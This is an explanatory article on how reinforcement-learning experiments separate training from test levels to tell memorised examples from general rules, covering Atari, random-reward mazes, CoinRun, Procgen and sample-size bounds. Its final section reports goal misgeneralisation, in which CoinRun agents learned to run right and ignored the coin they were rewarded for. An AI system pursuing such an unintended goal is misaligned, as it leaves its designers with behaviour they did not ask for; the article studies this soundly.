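# Training and test phases in reinforcement-learning experiments: telling general rules from memorised examples

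## Training phases, test phases and what counts as memorising

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of being shown the right answers. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to prefer the actions that brought higher rewards. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, steer balloons through the stratosphere and assign drivers to passengers.

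A program can score well either because it has learned a general rule for its task or because it has stored what worked in each situation it practised on. To find out which, experimenters keep some situations out of training and score the program on them afterwards. This split between a training phase and a test phase is routine in most of machine learning, but it came late to reinforcement learning, and some researchers still think it measures the wrong thing.

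### The parts of an experiment

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and picks an action, such as a joystick move. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. An episode is one complete run, from a starting position to an end point such as the loss of the last life.

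The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better by getting there sooner (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. Some learning methods estimate such values for each action and pick the action with the highest value, while others adjust the policy directly.

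If there are only a few possible situations, the agent can keep all this in a lookup table with one row per situation. Video games have far too many possible screens for that, so modern agents use a neural network, which computes an action or a value from the observation using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights. They are called frozen if nothing may change them during the test phase.

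Many environments come in different versions, called levels. A program usually generates each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. An exemplar is any concrete instance an agent encounters, such as an image, a game level or a mathematics problem.

### Two agents with perfect scores

Suppose each episode consists of one picture with a pile of apples on the left and another on the right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving towards the larger pile and 0 otherwise. Training repeats the same 20 pictures.

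The first agent is a lookup table. Each of its 20 rows holds one picture, pixel for pixel, and the action that earned the reward. If a picture matches no row, the agent moves left or right at random. The second agent counts the apples in both piles and moves towards the larger one. Both agents score 20 out of 20. More practice on these pictures will not distinguish them, and neither will a test phase that stops learning but reuses the same 20 pictures, because the table has a row for each one.

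When both agents see 20 new pictures, the counting agent scores 20 again and the table scores about 10. These new pictures are a held-out set, meaning exemplars that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. The set must be large enough that the table is unlikely to get a perfect score by chance. The table has a 1/2 chance of getting a single held-out picture right, a 1/8 chance of getting three out of three, and a 1/1,024 chance of getting ten out of ten.

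Real networks can behave much like the table. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) built a task in which an agent moves over a covered image of a handwritten digit, uncovers it piece by piece, and earns a reward for naming the digit. They replaced a growing share of the correct labels with random ones. No rule connects an image with a random label, so the agent can get those labels right only by memorising them. With a large enough network, the agent still scored perfectly on its 10,000 training images but failed on the test images, which shows that a perfect training score is possible even when there is nothing general to learn.

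An older example of memorising comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari games that researchers use as a common test of general competence. In its original form it was fully deterministic, so each game always began in the same state and the same sequence of actions always had the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent called the Brute that exploits this without a neural network. It records every sequence of actions and observations it has been through, replays the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random deviation to improve on it. The Brute beat DQN, a well-known neural-network agent, in some games, averaging 6,909 points against 3,501 in Asterix and 1,432 against 673 in Space Invaders. In Freeway it did much worse, scoring 1.1 against DQN's 32.2.

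Machado and colleagues then added sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's scores fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's barely changed, at 3,123 and 687. This is good evidence that the Brute relied on exact repetition. It is weaker evidence about DQN, because the agents also trained under sticky actions and the experiment kept no levels back for testing. An agent can cope with small disturbances in a familiar game and still fail in an unfamiliar one. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that common ways of adding randomness did not necessarily prevent or even detect overfitting, in which an agent fits its training examples so closely that it does badly elsewhere. Agents with optimal rewards in training could perform very differently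 on the test.

### Why scores came from the training environment

For decades, researchers scored agents in the environments where they had trained, partly because the classical aim of reinforcement learning is to collect reward while learning. An agent's early mistakes therefore count towards its performance. Murphy describes the usual measure, cumulative regret, as the agent's shortfall from the best achievable reward, added up over every step. An agent that learns fast has low regret, and there is no separate test phase after learning.

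Machado and colleagues objected to a separate evaluation phase because an agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then play well once scoring started. They proposed instead to report the agent's average score over the last episodes of training, with learning still on.

Even where a test phase existed, it usually reused the training environment. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the Atari collection, each trial consisted of 5,000 training episodes followed by 500 evaluation episodes without learning, on the same game. The researchers tuned the settings of their methods on five games and used other games for the final evaluation. This protects against settings that suit only a few games, but it doesn't show whether an agent is acting as a lookup table, because each agent was tested on the same game it trained on.

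Some researchers also argued that reinforcement-learning agents could hardly overfit to data. In supervised learning, a program learns from a finite set of labelled examples and can fit their accidental features. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting, and a simulator can supply more without limit. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues accepted this reasoning and concluded that fresh data for each evaluation would be enough to avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues later pointed out that a simulator is a fixed piece of code whose only source of noise is the random seed. If the seed stays the same, an agent with enough practice will exhaust the noise, and memorisation becomes inevitable. Fresh episodes therefore help only if they come from fresh seeds, so Zhang and colleagues proposed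 using one set of seeds for training and another for testing.

The classical aim still has advocates. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that most deployed agents follow a "train-then-fix" pattern, and that this is a mistake wherever a usable reward signal continues after deployment and the world is too complex for the agent to master beforehand. They hold that the best agents in such settings never stop learning. As tastes shift or machine parts wear out, a frozen policy performs worse until someone retrains it.

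In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave two reasons to care how well an agent performs when its policy is frozen after training. An agent that will go on learning still has to be reasonably good on its first day, or deploying it would be unsafe. And where safety audits are expensive, a policy that keeps changing would need a new one after each change. This position conflicts less than it seems to with that of Behdin and colleagues, who are asking how to get the most reward out of a deployed system. Finding out whether an agent has a rule or a store of examples means examining what it has already learned in training, and continued learning makes that harder to see.

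### An early case for families of problems

Whiteson and colleagues worried less about agents memorising a test environment than about designers fitting their algorithms to it. Their example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best policy is well known, so a designer could write it into an algorithm from the start and outscore every program that actually learns. Designers can easily do a milder version of this without noticing. With unlimited access to the simulator, they can try many settings and keep those that happen to suit it. Whiteson and colleagues call the result environment overfitting, because the learning method itself has become too specialised.

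They accepted that a method can be specialised, for example to hovering helicopters. In their terms, a designer fits a method by adapting it to the full range of problems it is meant for, and overfits it by adapting it to the particular problems in the evaluation at the expense of performance across that range. Their remedy is to define the range explicitly as a generalised environment, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution that fixes how often each one comes up. The evaluator then tests the method on new environments drawn from G. In one competition task of this kind, the agent had to hover a helicopter in a wind whose speed varied from trial to trial.

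In what Whiteson and colleagues call the open methodology, the designer is allowed to know G and sample from it freely. Under the secret methodology, the designer gets only a fixed set of tuning environments, and a trusted third party keeps the rest. Secrecy better protects against designers tailoring a method to the peculiarities of G, but it is hard to maintain outside one-off competitions. A companion paper by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same case for "parameterized problem generators".

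Their experiment used random variations on Mountain Car and two other classic exercises. They changed the scale and shape of the sensor readings between environments, and compared a learner that adapts to the range of readings it meets with one whose range is fixed in advance. For each type of learner, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 tuning environments, then ran the best combination on 100 new environments. The adaptive learner beat the fixed one in all three families of environments, and roughly matched a "cheater" that received the correct range for every environment. In a single environment, adaptation would have gained nothing, because the designer could have looked up the range.

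Whiteson and colleagues say they designed the variations to favour the adaptive learner, so the result supports the method of evaluation but provides little evidence about the learner. The agents also kept learning throughout each test trial. The experiment withheld knowledge from the designer. It tested whether a way of learning works across a family of problems, but did not test whether a finished policy does.

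### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues put the question about finished policies into formal terms. They start with the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, a rule for rewards, and a distribution of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, *c*, which determines which version of the environment the agent is in. The context may be a seed, a list of settings such as friction and gravity, or, in a medical application, the patient. It can change only between episodes, and the agent may or may not be able to observe it.

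The experimenter chooses a set of training contexts, $C_{train}$, and a set of test contexts, $C_{test}$. In the apple task each picture is a context, so each set has 20 members. Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the average return of policy π over the contexts in a set *C*. The generalisation gap is then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{train}) - R(\pi, C_{test}).$$

For the apple task, with a third agent that ignores the picture and tosses a coin, the expected figures are these:

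| Agent | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the apples | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has the same gap between training and test returns as an agent that has mastered the task. Its choices don't depend on the training pictures, so if the training and test pictures come from the same source, its average return is the same on both, apart from chance. A gap of zero therefore means only that the agent does no better on familiar examples than on new ones, and it may be equally bad at both.

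The experimenter's choice of sets can also make the gap zero. If the training and test contexts are identical, as in the older Atari evaluations, the gap is zero by definition, even for the lookup table. If the held-out levels are easier, a drop caused by memorising may not show. The size of a gap means little if the two sets use different reward scales.

Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents first by their return on the test contexts, with the gap between training and test return as a supplement. Suppose one agent earns 0.95 in training and 0.80 on held-out levels, while another earns 0.72 and 0.70. The first does better on the test, but someone about to use an agent in a new setting might still prefer the second, because its training score is a more reliable guide to how it will perform there.

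### Three choices in every design

In every experiment of this kind, the experimenter has to decide what to withhold from training. If the level generator accepts only a seed, the experimenter can withhold little besides seeds. If the experimenter can control the environment's settings, they can also withhold particular values of those settings. Suppose an agent trains with friction values between 0.5 and 1. A test at 0.7, if that value was not used in training, is interpolation because it falls inside the training range, while a test at 0.2 is extrapolation because it falls outside. A strict lookup table fails both tests. An agent that has learned a real but limited rule may pass at 0.7 and fail at 0.2, so failure outside the range does not prove that the agent memorised its training examples. Success inside the range may show only that the new examples were close to the old ones.

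The experimenter also decides what may still change during the test. If the lookup table keeps adding rows while it works through the 20 held-out pictures five times, it gets about 10 right on the first pass. After that it has every answer stored, because with two actions a single reward or its absence reveals the correct one, and it scores 20 on each of the four remaining passes. Its total is about 90 out of 100 on pictures that were all absent from training, even though it has no concept of "larger". A zero-shot test prevents this by giving the agent no practice on the held-out exemplars before scoring. Even with frozen weights, an agent with memory can still adjust during an episode, because the definition that Kirk and colleagues use lets a policy draw on everything that has happened so far in that episode. Anything in the agent that changes during the test while the weights stay frozen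 is its adaptive state.

A test score can be compared with the training score, which gives the gap between them, or with a score that requires no understanding of the task. *The Arcade Learning Environment* reported results for an agent that acted at random, one that always repeated a single action, and one that repeated a single action 95% of the time, along with a non-expert human player. Whiteson and colleagues' cheater provides an upper reference point, the score of an agent that already has the information the others must find out. Scores are hard to interpret without such comparisons. In the apple task, an agent that chooses at random gets at least 13 out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 13 is only weak evidence of partial understanding. If the larger pile happens to be on the left in 14 of the 20 held-out pictures, an agent that always moves left will score 14.

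## Tests on unseen levels from the same generator

The most common held-out set consists of levels the agent has never played, made from new seeds by the same generator as its training levels. An agent that scores worse on them may have memorised its training levels, or it may have learned a rule that is only roughly right. In 2018 two research groups avoided this ambiguity by setting tasks in which an agent could score highly only by memorising.

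### Rewards that no rule can predict

For *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chiyuan Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues built grid mazes with five objects each. Two objects are worth +1, two are worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode, so the maximum score is 2.1. An agent that doesn't reach the key within 200 steps loses 1. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes while a "test worker" played mazes from a separate pool of seeds. The test worker regularly fetched the latest weights but never sent updates back, so the experimenters could track scores on the separate mazes throughout training without the agent learning from them.

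They then scrambled the rewards in the training mazes by reversing the sign of each object's reward with probability *p*. The maze's seed determined which signs were reversed, so the same maze always had the same rewards. At *p* = 0.5, a bomb is as likely to be worth +1 as −1, and nothing on the map shows which. As with randomly labelled digits, there is no rule to learn, so a near-perfect training score can only come from recognising each maze and remembering its values.

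The figures below are for the simplest mazes, empty 9 × 9 rooms. They are averages over the three agents with the best training scores out of 20 runs. The held-out mazes always have ordinary rewards.

| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, held-out | Random signs, training | Random signs, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
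| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With random rewards, the networks memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly and ran short of capacity somewhere before 10,000. Yet the same kind of network, trained on 1,000 mazes with ordinary rewards, scored 2.0 on new ones. The random-reward test therefore measures how much a network can memorise, not how much a particular agent did memorise when there was a rule to find. It does refute the idea that game-playing agents see too many different screens for their fairly small networks to store.

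In an intermediate setting, with one sign in five reversed, agents that trained on 10 mazes scored 2.1 in training and −0.3 on held-out mazes. Agents that trained on 10,000 mazes scored 1.6 and 1.5. There were too many exceptions for them to memorise, so they relied on what was usually true.

Making the network larger did not worsen its results on new mazes. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues also tried a larger version of their convolutional network, a design that applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. It memorised more random mazes than the standard version (scoring 1.6 against 1.2 in training on 10,000 mazes) and did better on new ordinary mazes after training on 100 (1.4 against 1.2). A densely connected network, which has to learn about each location separately, scored only 0.9 on the same test. The researchers attribute the convolutional networks' advantage to the game, in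 which a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies.

Amy Zhang and colleagues, who set the digit task, also devised a random-reward test for simulated machines. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they divided the pole's possible angles into three bins. With a set probability, they multiplied the reward in each bin by a random number between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. Agents with a single training seed learned the random rewards. Agents with 100 seeds couldn't memorise them all and learned the true reward instead, except when every bin was random and no true reward remained. The pattern was similar for Thrower, a robot arm that tosses a ball into a box. Cartpole is a poor test of this, though, because any positive reward gives the agent a reason to keep the pole up, so it also does well on the original task.

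With ordinary rewards, these simple machines needed very few training seeds. Thrower's average held-out return was −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after 100. When the experimenters added four more boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, a gap between training and held-out returns remained even with 100 training seeds.

### Random starts and sticky actions

Atari researchers had long relied on added randomness to detect agents that memorise, such as the Brute, which ignores the screen yet beat the best learning agent on 45 of 55 Atari games. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues asked whether randomness could also prevent a neural network from memorising during training, or reveal afterwards that it had.

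Adding randomness did little to prevent memorisation. Starting each episode at a random place in the maze raised held-out scores slightly, but the agents still fitted the random-reward mazes almost perfectly. Sticky actions, which repeat the agent's previous action with a usual probability of 25%, made little further difference in the simplest mazes. In a larger room with obstacles, however, the two methods together made it harder for agents to fit a large number of random mazes.

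Adding randomness mostly failed to detect memorisation. Agents that did badly on new mazes kept high scores on their training mazes when the experimenters added sticky actions, random starts or both. The recorded runs, which the experimenters picked as illustrations, suggest why. When sticky actions moved an agent trained on only 10 mazes with tunnels one square off course, it stepped back, presumably because it had already visited the neighbouring squares while exploring. It coped even with 99% stickiness. In that test the environment carries out the action the agent chose one step earlier, which is usually still in the right direction.

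Random starts revealed that this agent had memorised its training mazes. When it started in a different part of a maze it had mastered, it stayed trapped in a corner until time ran out and finished with a score of −1.34. But random starts didn't reveal memorisation in another agent, which had trained on 1,000 random-reward mazes. That agent had learned to find its way from anywhere, but it had also memorised which objects to fetch in each maze. It could still recognise a maze after a random start because only its own position had changed.

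A harsher form of stickiness repeats the last action the environment carried out. At high settings, it drove scores below zero for both well-trained and overfitted agents, so it could not distinguish them. The experimenters concluded that researchers should keep separate test levels even when the environment is noisy.

Randomness may still be useful in training. In the CoinRun experiments described next, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved scores on held-out levels more than any of four standard remedies for overfitting, though the benefit seems to depend on the game.

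### CoinRun and Procgen

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past pits, saws and enemies to a coin at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game to find out how many levels an agent needs. They trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new random level in every episode. Each agent had 256 million time steps, however many levels it had. The experimenters then froze the weights and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes, and they repeated the whole exercise five times with new training sets. These are the percentages of levels solved by a simple three-layer network and by a deeper one:

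| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, held-out | Deeper, training | Deeper, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The gap shrinks from about 33 points to almost nothing. The agent with unlimited levels trained on roughly two million of about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so the chance that any given test level had appeared in training was about 1 in 2,000.

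Much of the 67% in the top row may require very little skill, so the figure may overstate how well the agent learned a general rule. In a later and somewhat harder version of CoinRun, a policy trained without seeing the screen still collected about half the coins.

The number of levels an agent needs also varies widely from game to game. Cobbe and colleagues tested agents on random mazes in which the agent sees only the area around it. With 16,000 training mazes, the agents solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. In a bigger platform game with many coins, the gap had nearly closed by 6,400 levels. The training score in that game also rose with the number of levels, from 10.4 with 1,600 to 16.0 with no limit. If the agents had relied on memorising levels, more levels should have made training harder. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large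 set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that then help on the hard ones.

The following year, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. Under its protocol, which became standard, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game's hard version or 200 of its easy version, and is tested on levels drawn from everything the generator can produce. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels.

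One experiment in that work imitated the fixed order of levels in Atari games. Every episode began on the same first level, success led to the same second level, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the experimenters shuffled the levels, test scores collapsed. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general and that their progress had been an illusion. The result is not very surprising, since the agents had rarely seen more than 20 levels and the maze agents did badly after training on 10. It shows that a rising score on a fixed sequence is not evidence of general skill. It doesn't prove that Atari agents lack general skill, because nobody shuffled the levels in the Atari games.

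### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Procgen protocol is still in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applied the 200-level split to agents that practise inside a learned simulation of each game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trained agents on seeds 0 to 199 and tested them on an unlimited supply of seeds from 200 upwards. Agents also still fail to generalise in some experiments. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with PPO, the most widely used training algorithm in these experiments, got steadily better at a single fixed environment while their scores on unseen levels stayed low.

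More levels still help. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on generated Super Mario levels and tested them on 1,000 held-out ones. All the agents earned reward for progress and for winning. "Killers" earned extra for defeating enemies and "collectors" for picking up coins and other items, while "runners" had no extras. The table gives the percentage of held-out levels won:

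| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

These percentages overstate how reliably the agents win, because a level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. An agent with an 18% chance of winning each attempt at every level would score about 86%. Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that they are measuring what an agent can achieve with repeated attempts. They report win rates only for held-out levels, so the low scores after training on 100 levels could reflect either memorisation or poor learning. They also kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, so the test levels may not be typical of the generator. They suggest that the killers declined at 50,000 levels because every agent had the same total practice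 time, so those with more levels saw each one less often.

Training on a larger variety of levels can also reduce performance on familiar ones. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compared navigation agents trained in one scene with agents trained in four. The extra scenes improved performance in unseen scenes but worsened it in familiar ones, both on the start-and-goal pairs the agents had practised and on new pairs. The suggested cause is that similar pairs need different routes in different scenes, so what an agent stores about one scene interferes with what it stores about another.

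Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, re-examined the measurement itself on eight Procgen games, with 200 training levels and 100 held-out ones. The main proposal is to measure a random floor, the return of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels. For three of the games Keshari also ran a longer training schedule:

| Game | Training steps | Random floor on held-out levels | Training return | Held-out return |
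|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 8 million | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 |
| Starpilot | 25 million | 1.67 | 29.98 | 27.87 |
| Fruitbot | 8 million | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 |
| Fruitbot | 25 million | −2.66 | 26.88 | 20.96 |
| Heist | 8 million | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| Heist | 25 million | 3.15 | 6.94 | 3.00 |

In Heist the agent collects keys to reach a gem, and each level gives a reward of either 10 or 0. After the longer training schedule, the agents solved about 69% of their training levels and 30% of new ones, while random button-pressing solved about 32% of the new ones. The agents improved measurably only on levels they had practised, which is the clearest sign of memorising in the recent Procgen results. The gap of 3.94 between average rewards on training and new levels would not be enough to show this, because agents that play new levels well could have the same gap. Starpilot's gap also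 grew, but its agents improved greatly on new levels too. The longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game and the shorter ones used 16, so the extra training steps may not be the only cause of the differences.

Keshari also found that the conclusion can depend on how the tester picks the agent's actions. A trained policy of this kind gives each action a probability, and the tester can either draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same weights scored 5.93 on held-out levels with the random draw and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. This is possibly because an agent that always takes the most probable action repeats a failing move forever, whereas a random draw would eventually break the loop. An agent that has learned something useful could therefore look like a memoriser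 that does worse than chance. Of twelve published Procgen codebases that Keshari checked, eleven test on held-out levels. All eleven draw actions at random for agents of this type, but nine merely inherit that setting from elsewhere in the code.

### Two ways to divide the seeds

The standard Procgen protocol trains the agent on a limited set of levels and tests it on the generator's full range. An experimenter can instead train on nearly all the levels and hold back a few for testing. The CoinRun agent trained on unlimited levels is the most extreme example, and the Mario agents trained on 50,000 levels come close.

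Training on few levels shows how much general skill a learning method gets from limited experience. It suits comparisons between methods because 200 levels are few enough to memorise, so a method that avoids memorising them will score clearly higher on the test. The test can include the 200 training levels, but this hardly matters because they are a negligible part of the full range. A bad result, however, applies only to that amount of experience. With the same learning algorithm, the deeper CoinRun network solved 67% of new levels after training on 100 levels and 98% after training on 16,000.

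Training on nearly everything shows whether an agent can handle whatever this generator produces, which is what matters to someone who wants to use the agent. But success is harder to interpret. For any new level, the two million training levels may include a close match, and an agent could pass by treating near matches as matches. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues describe their tunnel-maze agent as having a "soft" lookup table that tolerates small changes. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to measure how much the levels differ from one another. Arimura and colleagues list the lack of such a measurement among the limitations of their Mario study.

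In both protocols, a new seed changes the layout, colours and obstacles all at once, so when an agent fails, researchers can't tell which change it couldn't handle. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that combine random generation with settings the experimenter can control.

### What sample sizes can guarantee

In principle, mathematics could remove the need for held-out levels by proving that a good training score implies a good score everywhere. The simplest such result starts from a single policy that somebody has fixed in advance. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the *n* training levels are independent draws from the generator. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then limits the chance that the policy's average on those levels exceeds its true average by ε or more:

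$$P\big(R_{train}(\pi) - R(\pi) \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the average return over everything the generator can produce. The inequality does not apply directly to a trained agent, because training selects the policy for its score on these very levels. As *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) explains, the usual solution is to demand a guarantee that covers every policy the training could have selected. If there are |Π| of them, the chance that at least one has a misleading training score is at most |Π| times the chance for one. Setting $|\Pi| e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

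$$\text{gap} \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A neural network has a finite number of possible policies because computers store each weight with limited precision, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. But the number is enormous. A million weights of 32 bits each allow up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, so ln|Π| is about 22.2 million. With 200 training levels and δ = 0.05, the formula gives

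$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}180{,}000 + 3}{400}} \approx 235.$$

Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1, and a bound of 235 is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Bringing the bound below 1 would take more than 11 million levels, and bringing it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion. Reducing the precision of the weights doesn't make the bound informative. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives the example of a small network whose weights can only be +1 or −1, for which the bound is still vacuous with a million examples.

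Loose arithmetic is only part of the problem, because a guarantee for every policy a network can represent must also cover those that memorise, and the random-reward mazes show that training can find them. Better bounds therefore apply to the particular policy that training produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets ln|Π| as the length of a description that picks out one policy among all the candidates, so a policy with a shorter description gets a stronger guarantee. With 200 levels, guaranteeing a gap below 0.5 would require a policy that can be described in only about 140 bits, the size of 17 characters of plain text. PAC-Bayes bounds instead apply to a spread of similar policies at once. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these can be much tighter when good policies cluster together, but their basic form assumes independent data, which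 agents typically don't produce.

Held-out levels avoid the problem, because the policy is already fixed when it meets them. There is only one candidate, so the number of weights drops out of the formula. Allowing for errors in both directions, the 95% margin for 500 independent test levels is

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 500}} \approx \pm 0.06.$$

An agent that averages 0.80 on those levels therefore has a true average between about 0.74 and 0.86, regardless of the size of its network. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses the one-sided form of this rule and warns that it is not automatically valid on the training sample. The rule also fails if designers use the test scores to choose between agents, because the chosen policy then depends on the test levels.

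The number of independent levels matters most, and repeated attempts at the same level add much less. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) tested a game-playing agent on 256 instances from 32 new seeds and took its good scores as confirming that it had learned the principles of the game. If each seed gives one layout, the margin of error for 32 layouts is about ±0.24. For the 1,000 held-out Mario levels it is ±0.04, so an unlucky choice of levels can't explain the killers' drop from 82% to 68%.

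These margins apply to one finished agent. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, because their results can differ. Even a precise estimate of the return doesn't show which rule the agent learned. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that heads for the right end and ignores the coin scores just as well on new levels as one that looks for it.

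## Tests that withhold object types, combinations or rules

CoinRun's fixed coin position is one case of a general limit on tests with new seeds. Let *C* be the set of all levels a generator can produce, and suppose that two policies earn the same return on every level in *C*. Their average returns are then the same on every possible test set:

$$R(\pi_1, c) = R(\pi_2, c) \text{ for all } c \in C \;\Rightarrow\; R(\pi_1, C_{test}) = R(\pi_2, C_{test}) \text{ for all } C_{test} \subseteq C$$

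Only a level outside *C* can tell the two apart, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues changed the generator so they could move the coin. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always next to the right-hand wall, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

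An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it would run past a coin and then jump against the end wall indefinitely. They trained another agent further on levels where the coin had been moved, using a reward that their proprietary algorithm had inferred and a human had picked from two candidates. That agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

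The agents could have learned to head for the end wall, where the coin used to be, rather than simply to head right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a value function alongside the policy, and this function gave its highest values to positions at the wall. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The policy had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the value function had learned to value the wall.

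Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent does nothing sensible. Both failures produce a low test score, but only a failure of capability looks like memorising. The coin agents could handle the obstacles in new levels, which an agent that had only memorised its training levels would have had trouble doing, so they had learned a general rule, although it was the wrong one.

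The same researchers proposed a way to tell the two failures apart from an agent's path. They calculate how probable the path would be if the agent were heading for some goal, allowing for random slips, and how probable it would be if a fixed table turned each observation into a move. On a 20 × 20 grid, paths that led to the goal's old position had negative log probabilities of 14.1 for goal-seeking and 30 for the table, which made goal-seeking a far better explanation. The researchers also scripted a policy that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, then followed it. For this policy, the figures were 72 and 69, which left a 7% probability of goal-seeking. The method is hard to use on real agents because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

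In training, the coin agents would have done equally well by heading for the coin or for the right-hand end, so the test shows which rule the learning method tends to pick. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agents to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

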